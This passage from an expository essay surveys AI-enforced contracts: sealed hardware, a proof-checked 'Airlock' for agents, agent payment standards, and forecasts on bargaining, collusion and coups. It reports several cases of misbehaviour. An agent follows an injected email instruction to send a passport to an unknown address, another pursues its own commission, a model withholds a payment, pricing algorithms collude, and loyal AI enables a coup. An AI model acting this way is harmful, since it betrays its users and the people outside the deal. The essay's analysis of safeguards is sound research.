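An error rate of one in eight is high if money is at stake, though newer models would probably do better. A more basic problem is that reading a program is useful only if that same program will run.

### Hardware that both sides can check

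Some computer chips have a sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment, where a program can run without the machine's owner reading its data or altering the program. The chip can also prove to outsiders which program it is running by issuing a signed certificate, called an attestation.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, apply this hardware to an old problem in selling ideas. An investor won't pay for an invention he hasn't seen, but once the inventor explains it, he can use it without paying. A non-disclosure agreement helps only if she can find out that he used it and prove it in court. In the paper's design, the inventor and investor each send an AI agent into the sealed hardware, where hers reveals the invention and his evaluates it. If the agents agree on a price, the program releases the invention to him and the payment to her. If they don't, it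 deletes everything, whereas a human investor couldn't keep a promise to forget what he had seen.

The price still depends on outside options. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help. An inventor who could make 40 alone gets that 40 plus half of the remaining 60, for a total of 70. An inventor who could make only 10 alone gets 55. Without the hardware, neither inventor would reveal anything, and they would be left with 40 and 10. Both gain from the hardware, but the investor earns 45 from the inventor with the worse alternative and 30 from the other.

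The hardware is safe only up to a certain value, because the companies that run it could collude to steal a secret that is worth more than the risk of getting caught. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several providers, so that *k* of them would have to work together to read it:

*largest safe value = k × (chance that someone is caught ÷ chance that nobody is) × penalty for each provider*

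Suppose each provider that steals a secret has a 50% chance of getting caught and would then lose 1 million. A single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to 1 million. If three would have to collude to steal it, the chance that nobody is caught falls to one in eight, and the limit rises to 21 million. An inventor with something more valuable should reveal only part of it.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists ways researchers have extracted secrets from such chips, for instance by timing how they use memory. It also finds that a seller with market power can charge more if it can commit to forgetting what it has learned. Without that commitment, a monopolist is usually tempted to cut prices after selling to the keenest customers, so people wait to buy.

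The agents that use the hardware also have to trust it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play the inventor's agent and answer an investor's questions about an invention. Another model scored how much they revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| They were not secure | 0.30 |
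| They were secure (an unsupported claim) | 0.45 |
| They were secure, and a hardware check passed | 0.47 |
| They were secure, but the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed check. But an unsupported claim, which any dishonest investor can make, raised disclosure far more than a successful check then added. After a successful check, seven models revealed more and three revealed less, including GPT-4o, which revealed much less. The test simulated the chips and checks. Bottazzi and Park point out that with real ones, nobody outside could have seen what the agents revealed.

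### A proof before every action

Sealed hardware can show that an agent is running the agreed software, but not that the agent will behave well. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, check each of its actions instead. In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa, on these terms:

- The agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
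- It may send the family's passport only to the consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The agency earns 300 euros, held in escrow, once it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. The family gets this money back if the consulate refuses or 30 days pass.

For the hotel ratings, the two sides appoint an "expert", an AI model with a fixed prompt that scores hotels from photos and reviews, and agree in advance to accept its scores.

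The agency's agent works inside a sealed system called the Airlock, which also holds the passport and the escrow. The agent can act only through a few tools, such as one that books a room and one that sends the passport. With every request to use a tool, it must submit a mathematical proof that the terms will still hold, whatever the hotel or the consulate answers. The Airlock carries out the action only if a small program confirms that the proof is correct. Finding a proof can be hard, but the untrusted agent does that work, and checking the proof is easy.

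The agency earns a commission from the Hotel Belvedere, so its agent tries to book a room there. The expert has not rated the hotel, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5 from the record. It then books the Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros, leaving 1,100 for the other two nights. Next it reads an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address. It tries to do so, and the Airlock refuses again. It also tries and fails to collect its fee before the visa is granted. Once the consulate grants the visa, the agent proves that the job is complete and receives the 300 euros. The family doesn't have to approve the payment, so it can't withhold it as GPT-5.6-Sol withheld the caterer's payment.

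The travel contract specifies only what must remain true. The agent can divide the 2,000 euros among the three nights as it likes, provided it proves each time that the total stays within the limit. More familiar safeguards list the actions an agent may take, so whoever writes the list must foresee every way a permitted action could do harm. Ciliberto and colleagues proved, with a computer-checked version of the proof, that no agent can break the contract's terms, however hostile. The proof depends on several assumptions about the rest of the system.

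### What the family still has to trust

The family and the agency no longer have to trust each other, but they do have to trust the checking program, the Airlock's software, the chip that certifies that software, and the Airlock's description of each tool. If a payment company charges more than its description allows, the family can go over budget even though every proof was correct. A hotel can cancel a confirmed room. A hotel might also be able to sway the expert model through the way it writes its description. And if the agent runs on another company's servers, that company can read whatever the agent reads.

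Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties write down each of these assumptions before signing, along with who is responsible for it and what happens if it fails. That would give a wronged family someone to complain to, which users of the UMA oracle lacked. But the family would still need evidence and might have to go to court.

The Airlock also enforces a badly written contract exactly as written. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine one that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so the agent could satisfy every clause and deliver a useless trip. Their own travel contract has gaps too. It caps the total but not the price of a room, so the agent could spend 900 euros on one night. If the consulate refuses the visa through no fault of the agency's, the agency earns nothing for its work, and the family may have to pay for rooms it can't use. The 30-day limit at least ends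 a bad contract.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI agents to draft the terms, explain them in ordinary language and look for absurd results the terms would allow. This could help a family that can't afford a lawyer, but it is untested. The researchers have also not measured how often agents can find the proofs in time or what the whole process costs. A skilled negotiator might still slip in a harmless-looking clause that favours their own side, just as Mohamed Aziz's bank put the interest rate it wanted into his deed.

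The design doesn't protect people who haven't signed the agreement. Two mills could use an Airlock to fix the price of flour, and neither could cheat the other. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that credible commitments can support harmful deals and make threats more effective. They suggest that some contracts should need approval or disclosure before an Airlock will run them, but leave open who would decide. They also note that small firms will benefit only if the companies that host Airlocks offer reasonable terms.

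### What is in use in 2026

The standards now in use mostly record what an agent may do and what it agreed to, and leave enforcement to people. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, lets a user sign a digital mandate that sets out what an agent may buy and within what limits. A seller can check the mandate before accepting the order, and the signed record is evidence if either side disputes the purchase.

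The American Arbitration Association, which handles private disputes outside the courts, and the company Integra Ledger launched an open standard called the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026. The association's announcement, *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026), calls it the missing legal layer for transactions between AI agents. The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol* reports its backers' claim that deals between agents usually lack verifiable terms, a defined jurisdiction and a clear path to recourse. The association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* describes the protocol as a way to make legal terms easy to find and verify, and to attach them to the transaction.

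On that description, the protocol does part of a notary's job. It would help the caterer in ContractSim prove what the customer owed, but the caterer would still have to bring a claim. The association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* argues that existing legal systems depend on knowing who took part in a deal, what they intended and whom to hold responsible, and that AI agents don't fit these assumptions well. That describes the problem fairly, though the association charges fees for resolving disputes and so has a financial interest in how the problem is solved.

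The association has also begun to use AI as a judge. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) explains that its AI Arbitrator handles only two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. Human arbitrators still make the final decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), which adds that it is unclear how much automation the century-old federal arbitration law permits. The judge in CT-Bench had no human supervision, but it only had to decide who had promised to pay for a square.

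## What the historical record predicts for AI-enforced agreements

Short experiments such as CT-Bench and ContractSim can show whether AI agents keep their contracts, but not who would gain from such contracts over many years. Economists and AI researchers have mostly offered forecasts on that question. They disagree much as economists do about older commitment devices, so the older cases give some grounds for judging the forecasts.

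### Cheaper deals or stronger bargainers

The hopeful forecast is that AI will lower transaction costs, the time and money people spend finding a partner, agreeing on terms and making sure the other side keeps them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs help explain why firms do so much work themselves instead of buying it in markets. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to cut them drastically, including the cost of enforcing a contract. Jobs that weren't worth the trouble, such as getting quotes from thirty plumbers, would become worthwhile. Someone who buys a house once a decade could have an agent that draws on millions of earlier sales.

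Shahidi and colleagues write that greater efficiency doesn't determine who benefits, and recall that many economists wrongly expected the internet to even out prices by making search easier. (One of the five, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has a stake in how shopping agents develop.) According to a reply on the economics site Knowledge Problem, transaction costs may fall, but the new limit will probably be the effort of telling an agent what one wants and monitoring it.

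The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, is backing a similar idea with nearly £50 million. In the programme plan, *Scaling Trust* (2026), Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco note that nobody would draft a contract over two pence worth of pollution, but they imagine a delivery van's agent paying residents' agents for permission to use their street. They also want a lender to be able to prove that it deleted a borrower's financial history after deciding on a loan. Agents would verify such promises directly with each other, without a shared platform that sets the fees and can see everything.

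Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, question whether an AI agent will serve only its user. The companies that build it, and the advertisers who pay those companies, may act as what they call "shadow principals", steering its choices in ways the user can't detect. They also ask whether people with more money and computing power will win an arms race for better bots. Shoppers might then have to bargain individually instead of facing a common market price. But they add that buying agents could help consumers switch between platforms, and that nobody can reliably forecast the outcome.

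Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) add in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agents could negotiate far more often than people do. A small advantage in skill would then bring gains thousands of times, much as speed does in high-frequency share trading. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, take neither side. They list open questions for economists, including how people will want their agents to bargain, who should be liable when an agent breaks a contract, and how long an agent's record should follow it.

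### Whether agents give people more alternatives

In the standard bargaining formula, a party gets the value of its outside option plus a share of the remaining surplus. Optimistic economists expect AI agents to improve people's outside options by searching more widely. Others worry that weaker agents will win smaller shares and that some agents will hide options from their users.

| The shopper's agent | Best other offer it shows her | Her gain |
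|---|---|---|
| As skilled as the seller's | None | 20 |
| Less skilled, so it wins only 40% of the surplus | None | 16 |
| Less skilled, but free to search other shops | Worth 25 | 31 |
| As skilled, but run by a platform that leaves out rival shops | None | 20 |

In the third row, the agent starts from 25 and wins 40% of the remaining 15. If she could take the other offer only by ending the talks, she would get 25. She does better with a less skilled agent that can shop around than with a skilled one that can't. This matches the Sri Lankan simulation, in which competition between lenders mattered more than better land titles.

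Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users, according to Tomašev and colleagues, who call such studies preliminary. Hadfield and Koh cite the same work as evidence of "large disparities" between agents. CT-Bench (2026) can't settle whether more capable agents get better deals, because each model played a copy of itself.

The gap in skill might not last. The best human lawyers are scarce, but a company can copy a good agent at almost no cost. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to keep prices down unless more computing power makes an agent perform better, in which case people may pay more when more is at stake. They also note that an agent doesn't get tired of negotiating. This would help a busy buyer, but not a borrower who needs money by Friday, because his agent has to settle by Friday too.

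Skillful bargaining can also prevent deals. Hadfield and Koh explain that people often bargain better through someone less eager to settle than they are, and that it is easier to choose how eager an AI agent is than how eager a lawyer is. If both sides choose stubborn agents, there may be no price that both will accept, as when a buyer and seller both try Schelling's tactic.

The third row of the table depends on the shopper being able to take her agent to other shops. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which the user controls on any site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. A bowling-shoe agent needs no setup and has access to the platform's data, but it may steer the user towards what the platform wants to sell. A platform can also shut other agents out. LaMontagne reports in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*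 that in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity, which had allegedly accessed Amazon's site unlawfully and without permission, from using its shopping agent there.

A direct test would randomly assign shoppers a platform's agent, an independent agent or no agent, then compare what they paid for the same goods. ARIA is planning an Arena, a site in Britain where AI agents will run small businesses that sell real products, and it could host a version of this test. If independent agents got no better prices than the platform's own, the hopeful forecast would lose its main support. If cheap agents did nearly as well as expensive ones, there would be less reason to worry about an arms race.

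### Who can use the enforcer

In the older cases, people suffered most when only one side could make good use of the enforcer, as with Mohamed Aziz and his bank. AI could make this worse if one company writes the terms, supplies the agent that accepts them, holds the money and judges disputes, most of which Taobao did with human staff.

AI also gives the weaker side a protection that earlier debtors lacked. Sealed hardware lets both sides check which program is running, and a system like Proof-Carrying Contracts can block any action that breaks the terms. Medieval debtors had no comparable way to inspect a judge. But if the stronger side wrote the terms, the program will enforce them as written against the weaker side.

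A wronged party also needs someone to sue. Hadfield and Koh point out that firms must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and that nothing similar exists for AI agents. One solution is to register every agent to a person who is responsible for what it does. But the law seldom holds people liable for what they couldn't foresee or control, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" can foresee little of what it will do. Another solution is to let agents own assets that a court could seize. An agent with £1,000 could then make believable promises up to about that sum, and would have what Schelling called the right to be sued. Like Williamson's hostages, this would favour users who already have money to put in the agent's account.

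It may be easier to check an AI judge for bias than a human one. An auditor can submit the same dispute twice, changing only which side is the judge's regular client. If the verdicts differ, the worry about who controls enforcement is justified. If they rarely differ, it is still worth counting who brings the cases, because people who can't get a hearing benefit little from an impartial judge.

### Debts too small to chase

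Creditors have long let small debts go because collecting them costs more than they are worth. AI could change this, and there are few close historical precedents. As an invented example, suppose a shop has 1,000 customers and 20 of them each fail to pay a final £5. Chasing each debt by hand costs £20, so the shop writes off the £100 and charges everyone 10p more. If an AI agent can collect each debt for 10p, the shop recovers nearly all the money, and competition may force it to cut its prices by 10p. The other 980 customers would then save £98 between them, and the 20 would lose the £100 they would otherwise have kept.

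In money terms, the total has barely changed. Whether the change is good depends on why the 20 didn't pay. If they were careless, the other customers no longer have to cover for them. If they had lost their jobs, all 1,000 customers have lost a cheap form of insurance. The total also leaves out that £5 matters more to someone who has just lost a job than 10p does to anyone.

Cheap enforcement can also help customers make claims against companies. If a phone company overcharges 1,000 customers by £5 each, hardly anyone sues today, but each customer's AI agent could file a claim. Companies can already automate their collections, so customers have more to gain from new tools, but only if companies have to accept claims from customers' agents.

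Contracts may also become more detailed. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, summarises research by the economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry on why even billion-dollar contracts contain vague phrases such as "best efforts". If a contract distinguishes ten grades of performance, adding an eleventh means writing rules that separate it from the grades around it. The drafting work grows roughly with the square of the number of grades, while each new grade matters in fewer cases. Even a tiny drafting cost therefore keeps contracts vague. The cost of proving a breach doesn't have this effect, because the parties pay it only for things that actually happen.

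If AI agents draft almost for free, the parties can afford to spell out far more in their agreements. Rinehart gives reasons to doubt this will happen soon. Courts may not accept an AI system's logs as evidence. Every US state also bars nonlawyers from drafting legal documents for others, and these bans could cover AI agents.

More detail could make contracts harsher or kinder. A clause that fines a tenant for being three minutes late is easy to draft, and so is one that pauses the rent in a month without work. British courts in the Deccan would not uphold promises of leniency in a drought, but an AI-enforced contract could include them. However, the models in ContractSim left out clauses for bad weeks unless the researchers prompted them.

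Agents may also need forgiveness. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that breaks a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist forever, and they cite economic models in which erasing old records sometimes leaves traders better off. In the model of the law merchant, a cheat who paid damages could trade again, so a permanent blacklist would be harsher than that system. But an owner whose agent has a bad record can replace it with a new agent, so forgiveness and punishment both require a record that follows the owner.

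Lenders could measure the trade-off with the Ugandan solar trial's method of offering all borrowers the same strict terms, then randomly excusing some of those who fell into hardship. If strict collection cut the price of next year's loans by more than the struggling borrowers lost, most people would be better off with it. If lenders kept the extra money they collected, strict collection would benefit them at borrowers' expense, as the pessimists predict.

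### People who didn't sign

ARIA's delivery van example offers some hope for outsiders, because they would become parties to the deal. Suppose a street has 500 households and each van does 2p of harm to each household, or £10 in total. If the shortcut is worth £15 to the delivery company, a total payment to the households of between £10 and £15 would benefit everybody. Today, negotiating 500 contracts would cost far more than that.

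The older cases suggest that if every household must agree, the last one to sign can hold out for most of the £5 gain. They also suggest that if a majority is enough, the company can pay only the 251 households that will settle for least, as the old mill paid Anna and Ben and left out Carla. The van's owner has no reason to pay the residents unless they have a legal right to keep it out. A poor street would probably sell that right for less and end up with more vans.

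Agents may also collude against outsiders. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to charge above competitive prices in repeated games, and mention evidence of the same problem at German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. They warn that one company could sell agents to several competitors and help them keep prices high. Obadia and Greco acknowledge that agents with cryptographic tools might form cartels against people. A medieval guild had to expel members who broke a boycott, and this took effort and sometimes failed. A program that automatically punishes price cuts would make a cartel easier to hold together.

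Other harms can arise without anyone planning them. Shahidi and colleagues describe employers who receive so many AI-written job applications that they struggle to find the right candidate. Each applicant gains by sending more applications, but together they make the market worse, just as the miners who signed yearly contracts made strikes harder.

Researchers could test how serious this is by comparing towns where rival shops buy agents from the same supplier with towns where they don't, and tracking the prices paid by customers who have no agent. Higher prices where the shops share a supplier would support the warning about collusion. If those customers paid no more than before and had as many shops to choose from, fears for outsiders would look exaggerated.

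### Whether people could leave later

The choice between bring-your-own and bowling-shoe agents may last a long time. Peyman Shahidi told LaMontagne that both are technically feasible, and that the decisions companies and regulators are now making will be "hard to reverse once defaults are set". History supports him, because people who profit from an arrangement rarely end it themselves. Ottoman taxpayers, for example, waited 42 years to be rid of their creditors' tax collectors.

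But AI agents could help people leave together. The 100 traders stay with an old merchants' court because none of them gains by moving to a better one alone. Each trader's agent could make a binding promise to move if at least 89 others do. No trader would lose by this promise, because one who moved with 89 others would get 20.9 a year, more than the 19.9 he gets now. Agents could organise this in seconds, while medieval merchants would have needed months of letters.

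The old court could defend itself by paying each of eleven traders slightly more than the 2 they would gain from moving. If it controlled which agents the traders used, it could also ban agents that make such promises. Easy coordination therefore helps people leave only where they are free to choose their agents.

One warning sign would be a company that gives its longest-standing users worse terms than its new ones because it knows they can't easily leave. Regulators could also check whether people who switch to another agent can take their purchase history and ratings with them, which Taobao's sellers could not do. If users switched often and the difference in terms disappeared, AI agents would have weakened lock-in.

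### Orders that people can refuse

Rulers and creditors have historically needed other people to carry out their threats, and some of those people have refused. During Spain's foreclosure crisis, locksmiths in Pamplona agreed to stop changing locks for evictions. With the solar lock in Uganda, creditors don't need a locksmith who could refuse.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this argument to governments in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can limit his power by refusing to cooperate. If AI systems loyal to one person could do all their work, a strike or a mutiny would no longer stop him, and he could replace the people who had helped him to power. AI systems might also have secret loyalties. This is a forecast about AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons design and strategy,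 and about robots that can replace soldiers. Both are well beyond the systems of April 2025.

Acemoglu's argument implies that a ruler has little reason to keep his promises to people who can no longer hurt him. Edward I turned on a single group of lenders after he had replaced them. An AI workforce could replace nearly everyone whose refusal to cooperate might matter, including workers who also vote, like those who won the repeal of Master and Servant law.

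The comparison would be weaker if AI systems could also refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers check these systems for hidden loyalties and train them to follow the law. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and stop any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but think some would be hard for one person to remove.

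Waiting for a coup to test this forecast would be too late. An earlier sign would be a government running its police or tax collection with so few staff that their refusal to obey would make no difference, or replacing an AI system because it had declined an unlawful order. If AI systems refused such orders and leaders tolerated the refusals, the old limit on leaders' power would have survived automation.

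### Whether a superpower could promise restraint

A country with overwhelming power has the same difficulty making believable promises as Acemoglu's king. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to destroy them as independent states. If rivals don't believe that promise, they might start a war to stop the United States from developing advanced AI first.

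They describe two obstacles. First, penalties that look large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, new leaders bring new aims, so a sincere promise today is weak evidence of what the next government will do. Spending money just to look peaceful doesn't help, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early war and would spend it too.

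In their formal model, a penalty restrains an aggressive government only if it is at least as large as the government's gain from breaking its promise. In a hypothetical example, if crushing a rival is worth 100 to the government, a penalty of 60 fails because the government would sign the agreement, wait, then break it and accept the penalty.

But a rival that is unsure whether it will be crushed needs less reassurance. Suppose it would lose 30 from war now and 100 from being crushed later. It gains by attacking only if it thinks the chance of being crushed is above 30%. For it to be crushed, three things must be true: AI can give a country the power to crush its rivals, the United States will get that power first, and it will want to use it. If the rival thinks each is 70% likely given the ones before it, the overall risk is about 34% and the rival attacks. If American measures lower only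 the last probability to 60%, the risk falls to about 29% and the rival waits. Patell and Guest therefore find restraint more feasible when rivals are uncertain. The restraint may also need to last only until the rivals catch up.

One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is a modern hostage. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Williamson's story of the king's daughters suggests a weakness, because the host would want the chips for itself and might invent a violation as an excuse to seize them. It would be safer if the host could destroy the chips but not use them. Another idea is a switch that would cut the power to military data centres after an American first strike, but a false alarm could do enormous damage. Patell and Guest accept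 that Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

A country able to bind itself could face pressure to make promises it shouldn't, and the technology that enforces those promises could also lock in badly chosen principles. Rivals' behaviour would be better evidence that a commitment worked than their statements. If they cut back preparations for a preventive attack after the United States bound itself, the commitment would probably have helped.

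### Whether threats get stronger too

Better commitment devices make both promises and threats more believable. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Leskelä examines what this would mean for interactions among several advanced AI systems. She expects cooperative promises to benefit more than extortion, because verifying a complicated commitment takes effort from both sides, and the target of a threat can refuse to make that effort while someone who wants to trade will make it. Legal contracts also help cooperation more than extortion, since a kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages.

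She makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which anyone can understand at a glance. They suit threats well but can't express most useful trade deals. Her example is Soviet nuclear controls that sensors alone could apparently trigger. She notes that the Soviet Union told few outsiders about them, which defeated much of their purpose.

This exception may matter more in everyday markets than in wars. Remote locks and smart contracts are simple devices of this kind. A court might not enforce the penalty contract that would make the threat by Basu's landlord believable. A smart contract holding the merchant's deposit would pay the landlord without a court, as long as some source reported whom the merchant had served.

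Researchers could test her prediction by letting AI agents attach binding programs to promises or threats, and letting the other side refuse to read them. She would be right if agents mostly used the programs for promises, or if their targets lost little by ignoring the threats. If a single line of code were enough to extract better terms, courts and platforms would need to decide which commitments programs may enforce.
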